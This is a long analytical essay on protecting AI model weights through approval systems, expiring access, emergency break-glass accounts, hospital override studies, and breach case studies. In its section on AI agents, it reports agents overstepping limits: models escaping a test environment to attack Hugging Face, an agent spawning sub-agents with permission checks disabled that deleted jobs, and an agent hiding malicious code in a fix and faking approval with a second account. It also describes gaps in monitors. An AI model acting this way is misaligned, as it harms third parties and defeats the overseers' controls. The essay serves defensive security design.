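Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but didn't say how many there were or whether any applied to weights. Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. The effort reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Some of these accounts may have been able to reach the servers but not read the weights,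 and others may have been exceptions to the two-party rule. The automated accounts are a separate problem, because a program can't touch a security key and the published rule mentions only employees.

Anthropic gave a longer list of controls in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it has ten, including two-party approval. Privileged cloud users must also reauthenticate every hour, and the network rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Both of these controls could help against the stolen refresh tokens that Compass Security described. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

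Partners that run Anthropic's models in their own data centers must have equivalent controls. The controls Anthropic lists include role-based access, insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for model deployments. The list does not explicitly require a second person's approval before a partner's employee reads the weights, although Anthropic may consider this one of the equivalent controls.

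None of this stops people from using a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They took no weights, and a log of requests for the weights would not have revealed what they did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic found out from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes.

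### Who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic insiders. The policy's ASL-3 standard requires robust controls against basic insiders but leaves sophisticated ones out of scope.

The labels are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. Ruth would be a sophisticated insider even if she knew nothing about hacking, and she would remain one between grants of access because she could request another. If her company replaced all its standing access with JIT elevation, everyone still eligible to request access would remain outside the standard's scope.

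The ASL-3 standard covers a criminal who steals Ruth's account, so two-party control helps Anthropic meet it by defending against such thieves. Two-party control may also stop Ruth from acting alone, but Anthropic does not promise this under ASL-3.

Anthropic also excludes states that specifically target it, including by compromising its staff, because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to an insider who sells the weights to a criminal group or publishes them. Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections against sophisticated insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

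The definition also caused a public dispute about people outside Anthropic. A critic pointed out that the "systems that process model weights" include servers in data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies' data center executives therefore seemed to be out of scope too, whether or not Anthropic had authorized them to see the weights.

An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights. Even after asking colleagues, they weren't sure why the policy used broader wording. Under the narrower reading, a data center worker who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights is in scope. The employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said this was a personal impression and they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners.

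The critic answered that the narrower reading created a different problem, because Anthropic would have to be able to stop the data center staff. The critic doubted that it could, since someone with unlimited physical access to a server has many known ways to attack it. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which has no login for staff. But the outside review of Nitro assessed only its design and excluded physical security, so it can't settle the question.

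Neither side persuaded the other. The critic's concern about the broad wording seems justified, because readers of the policy couldn't tell whom it excluded. Whether Anthropic met its standard under the narrow reading depends on how well its partners' controls work, and Anthropic has published too little about those controls for outsiders to judge. The company could at least say how many people at partner companies fall under each reading.

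Sophisticated insiders and states using new combinations of unknown software flaws were still out of scope in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could protect weights against these adversaries. It also expected protection to get harder, because stealing weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers make models harder to misuse through their normal services.

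### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI described a similar approval system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), almost a year before Anthropic's report. A service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers that a policy specifies. Access to storage containing model weights requires multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless renewed.

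OpenAI does not say how long access lasts before it must be renewed, or whether a renewal needs the same approval as the original request. If renewals are easier to get, an employee might be able to keep access almost permanently, as someone could with repeated seven-day grants in Google's cloud service.

AccessManager also uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to help employees choose narrower roles. When an employee searches for a resource, the model suggests roles that give access to it. Without this help, the employee might request a broad role that is sure to work. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may suggest the wrong role. The employee can catch the mistake when making the request, and so can the approvers if the role requires approval. However, an approver who trusts the suggestion could miss that it gives too much access.

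The research environment blocks outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list, while Anthropic's bandwidth limits restrict how much data can leave in a given time. A company benefits from having both. A thief who could use an approved destination, such as an outside storage service, might get around the list, but a bandwidth limit would slow the theft. A bandwidth limit would not prevent someone from sending a small file to an attacker's server, but the list would.

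OpenAI also says that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but it does not say whether these exceptions ever apply to weights. Its summary of the controls that protect weights begins with "may include", which is weaker than its statement elsewhere in the post that access requires multi-party approval.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives multi-party approval as an example of the company's access controls for unreleased weights. It also mentions encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logging, but not expiring grants. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may still use expiring grants, but the framework does not show that the 2024 description is still accurate.

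*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges and remove shared services that might be vulnerable. It applied its strictest controls to work involving a model called Astra and paused many tasks until they could meet the new requirements. It also promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models but did not explain what had changed.

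### Practices, commitments and gaps

The table compares Anthropic's ASL-3 report and August 2026 post with OpenAI's 2024 post, governance framework and August 2026 posts. The last column lists details missing from those documents.

| Developer and subject | Stated practice | Commitment or aim | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to weights | A security key, a justification, a second party's approval and automatic expiry | Reduce exceptions and bypasses | Length of permission, number of eligible people, how it chooses approvers |
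| Anthropic: outgoing traffic | Bandwidth limits since 2025; computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default | Make the limits low enough that undetected theft is very difficult | The limits |
| Anthropic: standing access | Fewer people and automated accounts have it | Keep access to weights to a minimum | How many accounts remain |
| OpenAI: access to weights | Multi-party approval and expiring grants, as of 2024 | Assess its governance framework at least once a year | Length of grants, rules for renewal, number of exceptions |
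| OpenAI: outgoing traffic | Approved destinations only, as of 2024; stronger isolation for risky work since 2026 | Test the barriers continuously with its own models | Any limit on the amount of data |
| OpenAI: standing access | Reduced in the research environment | Move paused work into the stricter environment before it resumes | How many accounts remain |

The two companies describe similar practices, and both have hired outside security testers. Neither discloses the numbers that would show how well its controls work. As with Google, there is little security reason to withhold basic totals. There is a better case for withholding details of detection systems, as OpenAI does, because a thief could use those details to avoid discovery.

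### When an AI agent has the access

Approval systems are designed for a person who requests access and then does the work. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods "weren't built for". An agent can use an employee's access or request access under its own identity, and each arrangement creates different problems.

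ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents, so the company noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

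Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find the fault in her checkpoint during her two-hour grant. Daniel has approved the request, but he may not know that an agent will use the access. If the agent uses Ruth's login, the storage log will attribute everything it does to her. The agent could also pass the access to other agents, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a file it reads. Her company could reduce these risks by giving the agent its own identity, with fewer rights than Ruth has, and by naming the agent in the request.

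A common way to limit an agent's rights is to give it read-only access. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live systems. Read-only access works when the main danger is damage, but it does not protect weights, because an agent that can read a checkpoint may be able to copy it.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose a design for agents that request access themselves. The agent never holds a permanent credential for changing live systems. If it needs to open a port in a firewall, for example, the process works as follows:

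1. The agent proposes the exact change, including the operation, the target and the settings.
2. An admission system checks the proposal against the company's policies and signs a certificate for that change.
3. When the agent asks to go ahead, a broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and that it matches the request. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that neither the policy nor the state of the target has changed in a way that matters.
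4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to that change, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

If someone decommissions the network after the second step, the broker does not open the port. If the broker crashes and can't prove that it never attempted the change, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent must submit a new proposal. Each grant is therefore more like a colleague's approval of a single command at Google than Ruth's two hours of access.

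The design works only if the company's systems reject changes from any source except the broker. An agent that finds one forgotten permanent credential can bypass all the checks. He and Yu keep emergency accounts outside the agents' path, so people could still use them to repair a broken broker.

A larger limitation for model weights is that the design controls only changes, so it doesn't cover reading a checkpoint. A company could extend the design to cover reading, but the broker couldn't control what an agent did with the file after receiving it. To keep that control, the broker would have to work like a safe proxy, running the analysis itself and returning only the result.

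Agents may also try to fake approval. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It had removed the models' normal safeguards and given them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, models took unauthorized actions against real targets in ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine software fix and submitted it to a public project. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change appear approved.

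Creating a second account is much easier on a public website than inside a company that issues accounts only to its staff. But the case shows that a rule requiring two accounts isn't enough if one agent can control both. Anthropic's requirement for a physical key should make it harder for an agent to request access to weights without a person's help. The key would help less if the agent took over a session after an employee had used it. Companies should also require approvers to use a physical key, so that an agent can't approve a request from a stolen session.

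Time limits protect less against agents than against people because an agent may work much faster and can use every minute of a grant without breaks. Monitoring therefore matters more. ai.rud.is reports that, up to July 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of significant actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tools. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its leading models. However, this review happens after the activity, so it can't prevent an agent from copying the weights.

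OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, an agent with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy almost half of Ruth's one-terabyte checkpoint. OpenAI's restrictions on outgoing traffic are meant to prevent the data from leaving during that hour.

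These restrictions have to withstand models that are good at getting around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent running such a model might attack the access broker instead of submitting a request. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls". Blocking traffic by default and removing standing access are both preventive, but neither company has published enough to show whether its versions of these controls would stop a model like Astra.

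## Emergency access: design, audit and records of use

An approval system can block urgent access in two ways. Everyone who could approve the request may be asleep, or the system that handles requests may be down. Security writers use "break-glass" for both situations, but they need different designs. If only the approvers are unavailable, the login, the logs and the access broker still work, and an emergency route can rely on them. If the request system is down, all three may have failed too, so the route must avoid them and loses much of the protection they provide.

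The table gives a workable design for Ruth's company. The lockout column is based on Microsoft's current guidance for customers of its Entra login service and adds a two-person rule.

| | Approver too slow | Access system down |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The engineer on call, if already eligible | A short list of named administrators, two at a time |
| Credentials | The engineer's usual login and security key | Hardware keys in separate safes, with their PINs stored elsewhere |
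| Must not depend on | Any one approver or means of contact | The usual login, the access broker, the password vault or anyone's phone |
| Alarm | Immediate message to the security team and the data's owner | The same, with a separate check that the alarm works |
| Record | Normal logs and a session recording | Logs copied to storage the account can't change, and notes by the second person |
| Replacing credentials | Nothing to replace, because the grant expires | Every 90 days, when staff change, and after any use that could have exposed them |
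| Review | Someone outside the team, the next working day | A team chosen in advance, as soon as the emergency ends |

### When nobody answers

Suppose a faulty program starts overwriting checkpoints at 3 a.m. Ruth is on call and needs extra rights to stop it, but Daniel, who would approve them, is asleep. The simplest remedy is for the system to phone a rota of approvers in other time zones, one after another. A second person must still approve the request, so this adds little risk as long as Ruth can't choose who gets the call.

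If no approver on a rota can answer fast enough, the company could let Ruth approve her own request for a few actions. The emergency entitlement should let her stop programs but not read stored weights. Stopping a program discloses nothing, and someone can restart it in the morning, whereas reading a checkpoint could disclose the weights permanently and can usually wait. Emarsys's on-call entitlement made no such distinction, since it gave the Owner role without approval every night.

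For rare tasks that no narrow entitlement covers, Barrett and colleagues suggest granting broad access only with a second person's approval. They warn that broad emergency access often skips the safety checks that catch human error.

Some urgent requests start with an unexplained refusal, perhaps because someone changed a group or a policy the day before. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the refusal include a token the security team can use to find the cause. The system could also show more trusted staff the reason, such as a missing group membership, so that they can fix it themselves. People with few rights should get no explanation, because an attacker could use it to work out the policy. Diagnosing refusals quickly gives engineers fewer reasons to use the emergency route.

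### When the access system is down

Microsoft lists several ways a customer can lose all administrative access. The customer's own login server may fail, or a mobile network outage may stop administrators from receiving the calls and texts they use to log in. The last Global Administrator may also leave, and someone may then delete that person's account in the customer's own directory.

A company can also lock itself out by removing standing privilege carelessly. In Microsoft's system, if the company requires approval to activate the two roles that control other roles but names no approvers, the people currently active in those roles become the approvers by default. If everyone in those roles is eligible rather than active, nobody can approve a request, so nobody can become active to correct the mistake. The same lockout happens if all the named approvers have left the directory.

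Microsoft recommends that a company keep at least two emergency accounts permanently active as Global Administrator. The accounts exist only in the cloud, so a failure in the company's own directory can't disable them. Administrators sign in to them with a hardware security key or a certificate, and the method must differ from the one they use every day. The company exempts the accounts from any Conditional Access rule that could block a login, and keeps the keys in fireproof safes in separate places. Administrators should use the accounts only from a designated secure workstation.

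Google uses a different method when the system that decides which computers to trust fails. That system normally ignores a computer's network location. Barrett and colleagues say staff should be able to bypass it only from "panic rooms", whose network connections Google trusts because the rooms have extra physical controls. Like Google's offline lockout keys, this method replaces a software check with a physical check on who can enter a room.

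The physical steps can have hidden dependencies. A security key is useless if the combination to its safe is in the password vault that has failed, or if the office door checks badges against the same broken login system. Ruth's company should trace every step from the first phone call to the login and list what each one needs. If the login uses a device that needs a network connection, Microsoft recommends two network paths that can't fail together, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile network.

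A supplier can also add a dependency to emergency access. In September 2024, the security firm NVISO (2024) warned that Microsoft would soon require multifactor authentication for its main administration websites, with no exception for emergency accounts. A company that protected its emergency account with only a long password had to add another factor or risk first encountering the requirement during an outage.

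Some administrators want a further fallback. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025) describes giving the Global Administrator role to an application instead of a person, because certain applications are not subject to the sign-in rules that might lock people out. The application's private key stays on a hardware device. The role has to be broad because it is hard to predict what will go wrong. The post reports that a poll on the idea drew 817 votes but no clear consensus. One reason for caution is that the approach creates another permanent, very powerful identity that few people may remember to check.

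### Alarms, drills and replacement

Microsoft's sample alarm classes any login by an emergency account as critical and notifies other administrators by email or text message. It identifies these accounts by user ID, so a company that also has an emergency application would need a separate alarm for it. The alarm may also fail in the same outage that makes the account necessary. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* therefore recommends an independent "heartbeat", a regular test signal whose absence shows that monitoring has stopped.

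Microsoft advises preserving the logs after any use of an emergency account and deciding whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Reviewers should then check that the person did only what the emergency required. Microsoft lets companies choose between shared emergency accounts and a separate one for each administrator. With a shared account, the log doesn't show who logged in, so reviewers depend on the record of who opened the safe. Separate accounts avoid this problem and work better for people far from the office, but a company with ten administrators would have ten permanently privileged accounts.

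Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and whenever staff change. Someone logs in with each account, performs an administrative task and confirms that the alarm goes off. If faults occur at random and only drills 90 days apart reveal them, they go unnoticed for 45 days on average. A company should therefore also run a drill after it or its supplier changes sign-in rules.

Microsoft also advises telling the monitoring staff before a drill. This avoids a false alarm, but the drill then doesn't test how they respond to an unexpected alert. A dishonest administrator could also misuse the account during an announced drill, when staff expect to see it used. An occasional drill that only one senior person knows about would address both problems.

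Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days, or immediately after staff changes. The main guidance requires credentials that never expire. The two are compatible because a planned replacement includes a test, whereas an automatic expiry may go unnoticed until an emergency. The company should replace and test one account's credentials before changing the other's. It should also change the safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves.

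### Whether emergency accounts may hold permanent rights

RAND warns that emergency access routes can be weaker than the main one. An attacker can bypass a careful approval process through an emergency account that has permanent privileges and is exempt from the usual sign-in rules. At Ruth's company, two such accounts add 336 account-hours of privileged access a week, compared with 60 for all ordinary grants. That comparison overstates the danger, because an attacker can't phish a hardware key locked in a safe.

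Bistolfi and colleagues argue that emergency accounts should hold no permanent rights. A person could use such an account only to request brief, powerful access, which would require approval from several people and an immediate alert to the security team.

They support this with the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in 2024, which they attribute to an account with "exactly this type of elevated access". By their own description, however, the attacker entered through an old test account that had accumulated rights and that nobody was keeping for emergencies. The case is a good argument for removing forgotten rights, but it is weak evidence about an emergency credential that someone tests every quarter.

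Their design works when an approver is slow to respond, but it can't work in a lockout. Ruth's company also needs Microsoft's design for lockouts. It should forbid the use of the lockout accounts while the normal system works, because it would be reckless for an engineer to use them just because a colleague is slow to answer.

Dividing control of an emergency account between two people can make its permanent rights less useful to a thief or a dishonest administrator. If one person can open the safe that holds the security key and only another knows the key's PIN, neither can log in alone.

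Someone who can repair the access system can usually give themselves other rights, including the right to read checkpoints. The company could encrypt the weights with keys that the access system's administrators don't control and that two other people must release. A thief who obtained an emergency account could still cause great disruption but couldn't decrypt the weights. The keys would need their own recovery plan, because if the company lost them, it couldn't use the stored weights either.

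### Allowing access first and checking afterwards

Some researchers have proposed treating exceptional access as normal. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, pointed out that security systems account for the risk of allowing access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. In his example, an employee arrives early to print a proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings and the administrator is away. Letting staff edit those settings would normally be unacceptable, but refusing this employee means missing a deadline.

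Povey divided actions into those the rules allow (legitimate), those they forbid (dangerous), and those in between (questionable). His "optimistic" system allows questionable actions and lets an administrator check them later. It assumes that people mostly behave well, that they seldom need exceptions, and that an administrator can repair any damage.

To satisfy the last assumption, Povey required every questionable action to have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. For example, if the employee made the printer worse, the administrator could restore the old settings. The system must identify the user, run only actions that someone has certified as reversible, and write enough information to an append-only log to undo each one. Povey built a prototype called tudo for the Solaris operating system. It intercepted programs' requests to the operating system, checked them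 against a policy and could restore changed files.

Researchers later applied similar ideas to medical records. In some models, a policy lets users override certain refusals, provided someone audits the access. Dekker went further in a thesis on a system that relies mainly on automated audits. It let doctors keep working when a patient's consent was missing or a policy was out of date, and sort out the problem later. He noted that the Dutch national network for exchanging health records reflected a similar design choice. In a draft standard, ISO, the international standards body, describes log analysis as the primary means of controlling access in unforeseen or emergency cases.

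Peisert and Bishop (2010) argued strongly for flexibility in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, comparing too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. They also thought existing break-the-glass methods still had gaps.

Povey thought his approach suited health care, where work is urgent and collaborative, better than finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience. But his recovery method can only reverse changes to a record, so it doesn't help when an employee reads a patient's diagnosis out of curiosity. Hospitals accept this risk because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may kill the patient. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires them to have an emergency access procedure. Microsoft publishes guidance on how its emergency accounts relate to this requirement.

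Reading model weights is just as irreversible, and waiting usually does much less harm. Suppose one urgent request in 10,000 is dishonest, and a theft costs the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Granting every request immediately would then cost an average of $7,800 per request, probably far more than having an engineer wait an hour for an approver. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, and the training cost is only a rough stand-in for the loss, but dishonest requests would have to be much rarer for granting access before approval to make sense.

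With optimistic access, engineers at Ruth's company could change job schedules, restart servers or edit settings without approval, provided the system kept the old versions. This approach would suit a checkpoint only if Ruth had to use a safe proxy.

### How often hospital staff use exceptions

Hospitals have the best records of what happens when people can override access rules. Many Norwegian hospitals have two kinds of exception. Self-authorization is for ordinary work that the rules didn't foresee, such as treating a patient who has moved between departments as their diagnosis changed. Emergency access usually has more safeguards. Staff may have to type a reason and their password, repeat this for each part of the record, and finish within a time limit. Norway's code of practice requires hospitals to follow up every use.

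Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to be exceptional. They also found that checking the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was too large and the stated reasons were often uninformative or chosen from a standard list.

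*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis (Hystad, 2014), gives figures from a study by Rostad of eight hospitals over one month. Staff self-authorized 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened records, but used emergency access only 67 times. The thesis gives this as 0.07% of the total, but its other figures imply about 0.02%.

Emergency access may have stayed so rare because it took extra steps and was always followed up. But real emergencies are also less common than gaps in the rules, and staff had little reason to use emergency access when the easier route was enough.

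*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites a higher figure from earlier Norwegian research. Staff had used self-authorization to open about half of some 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had used it. This is consistent with the 17%, because staff may open a record many times, and the record counts toward the half if they used self-authorization even once.

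Exceptions also became a habit at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, where they accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened, according to Hystad. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half found the process irritating and the other half said you get used to it. A third of the most frequent users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave, so a reason picked from a menu is weak evidence that someone needed access.

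Rikshospitalet's staff opened records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those were exceptions and each took one minute to check, the checks would take 2,500 hours a month, enough work for about 16 full-time reviewers. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also found, using a simulation, that a complete check was infeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. The paper suggested that linking access to decisions about a patient's treatment would probably help.

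Hystad studied a hospital trust in southern Norway that had introduced such a system in 2012. He questioned users and administrators in several rounds and examined reports from the record system. Staff still often needed exceptions, and nobody followed up the logs systematically. The trust had also given staff wider standing access than it originally wanted, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome.

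Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, found similar problems at four hospital trusts. None systematically checked and followed up employees' access to records. At two, employees had lent each other their usernames and passwords, so even a careful reviewer might blame the wrong person for opening a record.

Software can make the review manageable. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012. A program compared about 7.3 million record openings with eight suspicious patterns and gave 150 openings an especially high score. The hospital passed 29 of these to the heads of clinics. Hystad doesn't say how many of the 29 were misuse, and the pilot could not show how many improper openings had received a low score.

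Logging can also discourage legitimate access. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. An engineer who expects reviewers to be accusatory might similarly hesitate to use a break-glass key during a real outage. Regular drills could help by making legitimate use of the key less unusual.

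Hospital medicine cabinets have a comparable problem, because nurses can override the controls to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links unnecessary overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about when overrides are allowed. Its suggested remedies include writing prescriptions on time and recording the reasons for overrides so that administrators can fix the cause.

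The Norwegian figures are old and come from work more urgent than most engineering, so the 17% may not apply to an AI company. Even at that rate, only about five of the thirty grants Ruth's company makes each week would be exceptions, so someone could investigate each one.

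## Breach reports: stolen accounts with permanent administrative rights

Attackers who took over employees' accounts at Twitter, Uber, LastPass and apparently Stryker did much of their damage with rights that already existed. Such breaches are a common argument for removing standing privilege. But the attackers took different routes, so a control that would have stopped one might not have stopped another. For each case, it helps to ask whether the attacker would still have succeeded if the rights had been narrower or had expired between tasks, or if a second person had needed to approve the action.

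The evidence varies in quality. A regulator investigated the LastPass breach and published its findings. Twitter and Uber described their own breaches within about two weeks, while they were still investigating. The most important details about Stryker come from an anonymous source.

### Twitter's support tools

On July 15, 2020, attackers phoned a small number of Twitter employees and tricked them into revealing their logins. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), some of the first victims had no access to account management tools. The attackers used their logins to learn how the company worked, then targeted other employees who did have access. They also got past Twitter's two-factor authentication.

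The attackers used the tools to target 130 accounts. They reset the passwords of 45 and tweeted from them, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. Input's *Former Twitter employees say firm's security practices are ripe for hacking* cites reports that they made about $120,000 in bitcoin. Twitter noticed the attack the same day, which is unsurprising because the tweets were public. To contain it, the company temporarily stopped many other users from tweeting or changing their passwords.

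Access to the support tools was the right that mattered. *More than 1,000 people at Twitter had ability to aid hack* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that over a thousand staff and contractors had this access earlier that year. Twitter said it strictly limited access and regularly audited permissions. The former employees were anonymous, but Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, partly supported their account when he told investors that the company had fallen behind on restricting its internal tools (ITPro, *More than 1,000 Twitter employees had the security access needed*, 2020).

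The number of people with access matters because attackers need to fool only one of them. If each person has a 1% chance of falling for a convincing phone call, attackers who call a hundred people with access have a 63% chance of success. If only ten people have access, the chance is about 10%.

Expiry would probably have done little. Support staff need their tools all day, so a grant would have to last for a whole shift, and a phone call is most likely to reach people while they are at work. Letting staff open an account only after its owner had asked for help looks more promising, because the attackers would then have needed a believable support request for each of the 130 accounts. Barrett and colleagues describe this kind of check for customers' payment details. Some exceptions would be necessary, because a user who has lost access to an account can't easily prove that they own it.

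Twitter could also have required a second employee to approve password resets on the accounts that could do the most harm if stolen. The attackers had already fooled several employees and might have fooled an approver too, but they would have had to avoid raising suspicion as the requests piled up. Such controls slow down support. After the attack, Twitter sharply reduced access to its tools and warned users that it would respond more slowly.

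### Uber and the password in a script

In September 2022, an attacker logged in to Uber using an outside contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. Uber's two-factor system blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one of the repeated login prompts.

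The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, which had elevated permissions in tools including Google's office software and Slack, the company's messaging service. The attacker posted a message to the whole company and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image. Uber said its monitoring identified the problem quickly, but did not give the date of the first login. Because the attacker announced the breach, it is hard to judge how long a quieter intruder would have gone undetected.

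The damage was limited. The attacker downloaded some Slack messages and accessed or downloaded invoice information. The attacker also reached a dashboard of reported security flaws, but Uber had already fixed the flaws in any reports the attacker could see. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases of sensitive customer information. Uber still had to disable internal tools, replace keys for many services and freeze changes to its code.

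Uber did not explain how one contractor's login led to the more powerful accounts. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) attributes this to scripts containing privileged administrators' credentials, which were in a shared folder on the internal network. This part is less certain than the rest because KPMG's account is second-hand and Uber's statement mentions no scripts.

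If KPMG is right, the case shows that the usual way of counting privileged users misses some of them. People write passwords into scripts so the scripts can run unattended. Everyone who can read the folder then effectively has the rights of the account the password belongs to, but a list of privileged accounts would show only that account. If two thousand employees could read the folder, a company that had put all its administrators on two-hour grants would still have two thousand people with standing privilege.

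Temporary grants for employees would not have changed this, because the password would have worked whether or not anyone held a grant. Requiring a second approver would not have helped either, unless the systems that accepted the password also checked for approval. The company would have needed to remove the password from the script and have the script obtain a short-lived credential each time it ran. Where employees' own accounts had permanent elevated permissions, temporary grants might have reduced what the attacker could do with them.

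### LastPass and the keys in one vault

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022, an attacker stole a copy of its customer database. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes the theft in unusual detail.

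LastPass kept backups of the database in AWS storage. Reading them required an AWS access key to reach the files and a second key to decrypt them. LastPass stored the second key, encrypted, in its source code repositories. Only four senior engineers had the third key needed to decrypt it, which they kept in their LastPass work vaults.

This looks like a lock that needs several keys, but the attacker was able to collect them all from two employees:

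1. The attacker took over a software developer's work laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, which yielded the encrypted second key. On August 11, the developer's account tried to change access permissions that it had no right to change, and this set off an alert.
2. On August 12, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers, through an outdated version of a media program that the engineer used privately. Malware recorded the engineer's master password, and a stolen cookie got the attacker past the second login check.
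3. The engineer's work vault contained both the AWS access key and the third key.

The ICO could not confirm that the same attacker was responsible for both break-ins. LastPass responded to the first one by replacing its AWS access keys between August 16 and 18. But the attacker exported the engineer's vault on August 20, when the vault presumably held the new key. LastPass did not know about the engineer's home computer and believed the backups were safe because the attacker had only the encrypted form of the second key.

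AWS logs show that the attacker copied data from August 19 to September 22. The first alert from this second break-in came on October 15, more than three weeks after the copying ended. It went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from GoTo, LastPass's sister business, and nobody was sure who should investigate. LastPass's security team did not learn of the alert for another 18 days.

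The attacker obtained the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in the UK alone, and the encrypted contents of about 1.2 million vaults. LastPass does not have its customers' master passwords, so the attacker could not simply decrypt the vaults, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had. However, an attacker with a copy of a vault can keep guessing a weak master password for years, even if the customer changes it after the theft, because the change does not affect the stolen copy. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports independent investigator ZachXBT's claim that hackers stole $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users in December 2024.

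Temporary access would have suited the work in this breach better than in any other described here. Engineers rarely need to read a backup of the whole database, so they could have gone without that right on most days. A thief with the engineer's vault would then have had to request access or wait for the engineer to need it. But the AWS access key itself would have had to stop working between grants. A time limit on the engineer's access to the vault would not have been enough, because anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it.

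If AWS had required a second person's approval to release the files, the theft would probably have been stopped. LastPass was already investigating one break-in, so a request to read the entire customer database should have prompted questions. Splitting the keys between two engineers would have had a similar effect, because the attacker found two of the three keys in one vault.

The alerts also show that narrow rights can help expose an intruder. The August alert came when an account attempted something it was not allowed to do, and the October alerts came when the attacker tried things outside the account's normal activity. The ICO mentions no alert during the five weeks of copying, when the attacker had valid keys. Narrower rights would have left an intruder with fewer permitted actions and made them more likely to trigger an alert.

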